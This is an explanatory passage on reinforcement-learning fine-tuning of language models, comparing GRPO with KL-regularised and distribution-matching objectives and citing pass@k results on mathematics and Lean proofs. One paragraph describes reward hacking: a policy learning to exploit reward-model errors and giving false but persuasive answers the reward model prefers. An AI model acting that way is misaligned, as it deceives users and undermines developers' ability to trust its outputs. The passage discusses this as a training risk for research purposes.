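Reward training can raise coverage as well as reduce it. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty and 70.4% with the forward-KL version. With Llama, the same kind of training lowered the average from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, 49.6% with the reverse-KL penalty and 54.4% with the forward-KL version.

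### Is p* worth matching?

Korbak and colleagues consider the loss of variety a failure in itself. They see a language model as a model of a distribution over texts, and they think training should update that distribution without destroying it. They would not want the model to write only one text, even if a perfect reward identified that text as the best.

Other alignment researchers object that people often want the single best output. If a model can tell which answer is best, choosing at random between it and a worse one only lowers the average quality. Variety is useful when a system makes several attempts, but the reward can express this directly, for example by crediting each attempt for solving a problem that the previous attempts failed to solve, so that near-copies get little reward.

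On this view, there is no special reason to keep the base model's proportions. If 99% of the base model's correct outputs are the same proof, ten samples from p_F will all be that proof about 90% of the time. The critics still find the KL penalty useful during training, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's changes so that developers can update the reward model before the policy learns to exploit its errors.

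Defenders of p* reply that the reward may never be good enough to maximise safely. If a reward model sometimes prefers a false but persuasive answer, the policy that maximises reward will give that answer. Staying close to the base model limits how far the policy can follow such errors. The case for p* is stronger when the model is meant to predict. A model asked what a certain kind of document would contain should reproduce the range of possibilities, so the correct procedure is to condition the base model on the evidence.

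Both sides largely accept that the better choice depends on whether the model is meant to choose actions or to represent a distribution of texts. In the Lean experiments, GRPO was better for someone who would use only the first proof, with 70.0% accuracy against 62.0% for α-DPG at α = 0.25. But the untrained model overtook GRPO at about 16 attempts, and with 256 attempts and an automatic checker, the α-DPG model solved 15 more of the 200 problems than GRPO did. Rewarding pass@k directly, as the critics' argument would suggest, gave almost the same coverage as α-DPG but hardly improved first-attempt accuracy.
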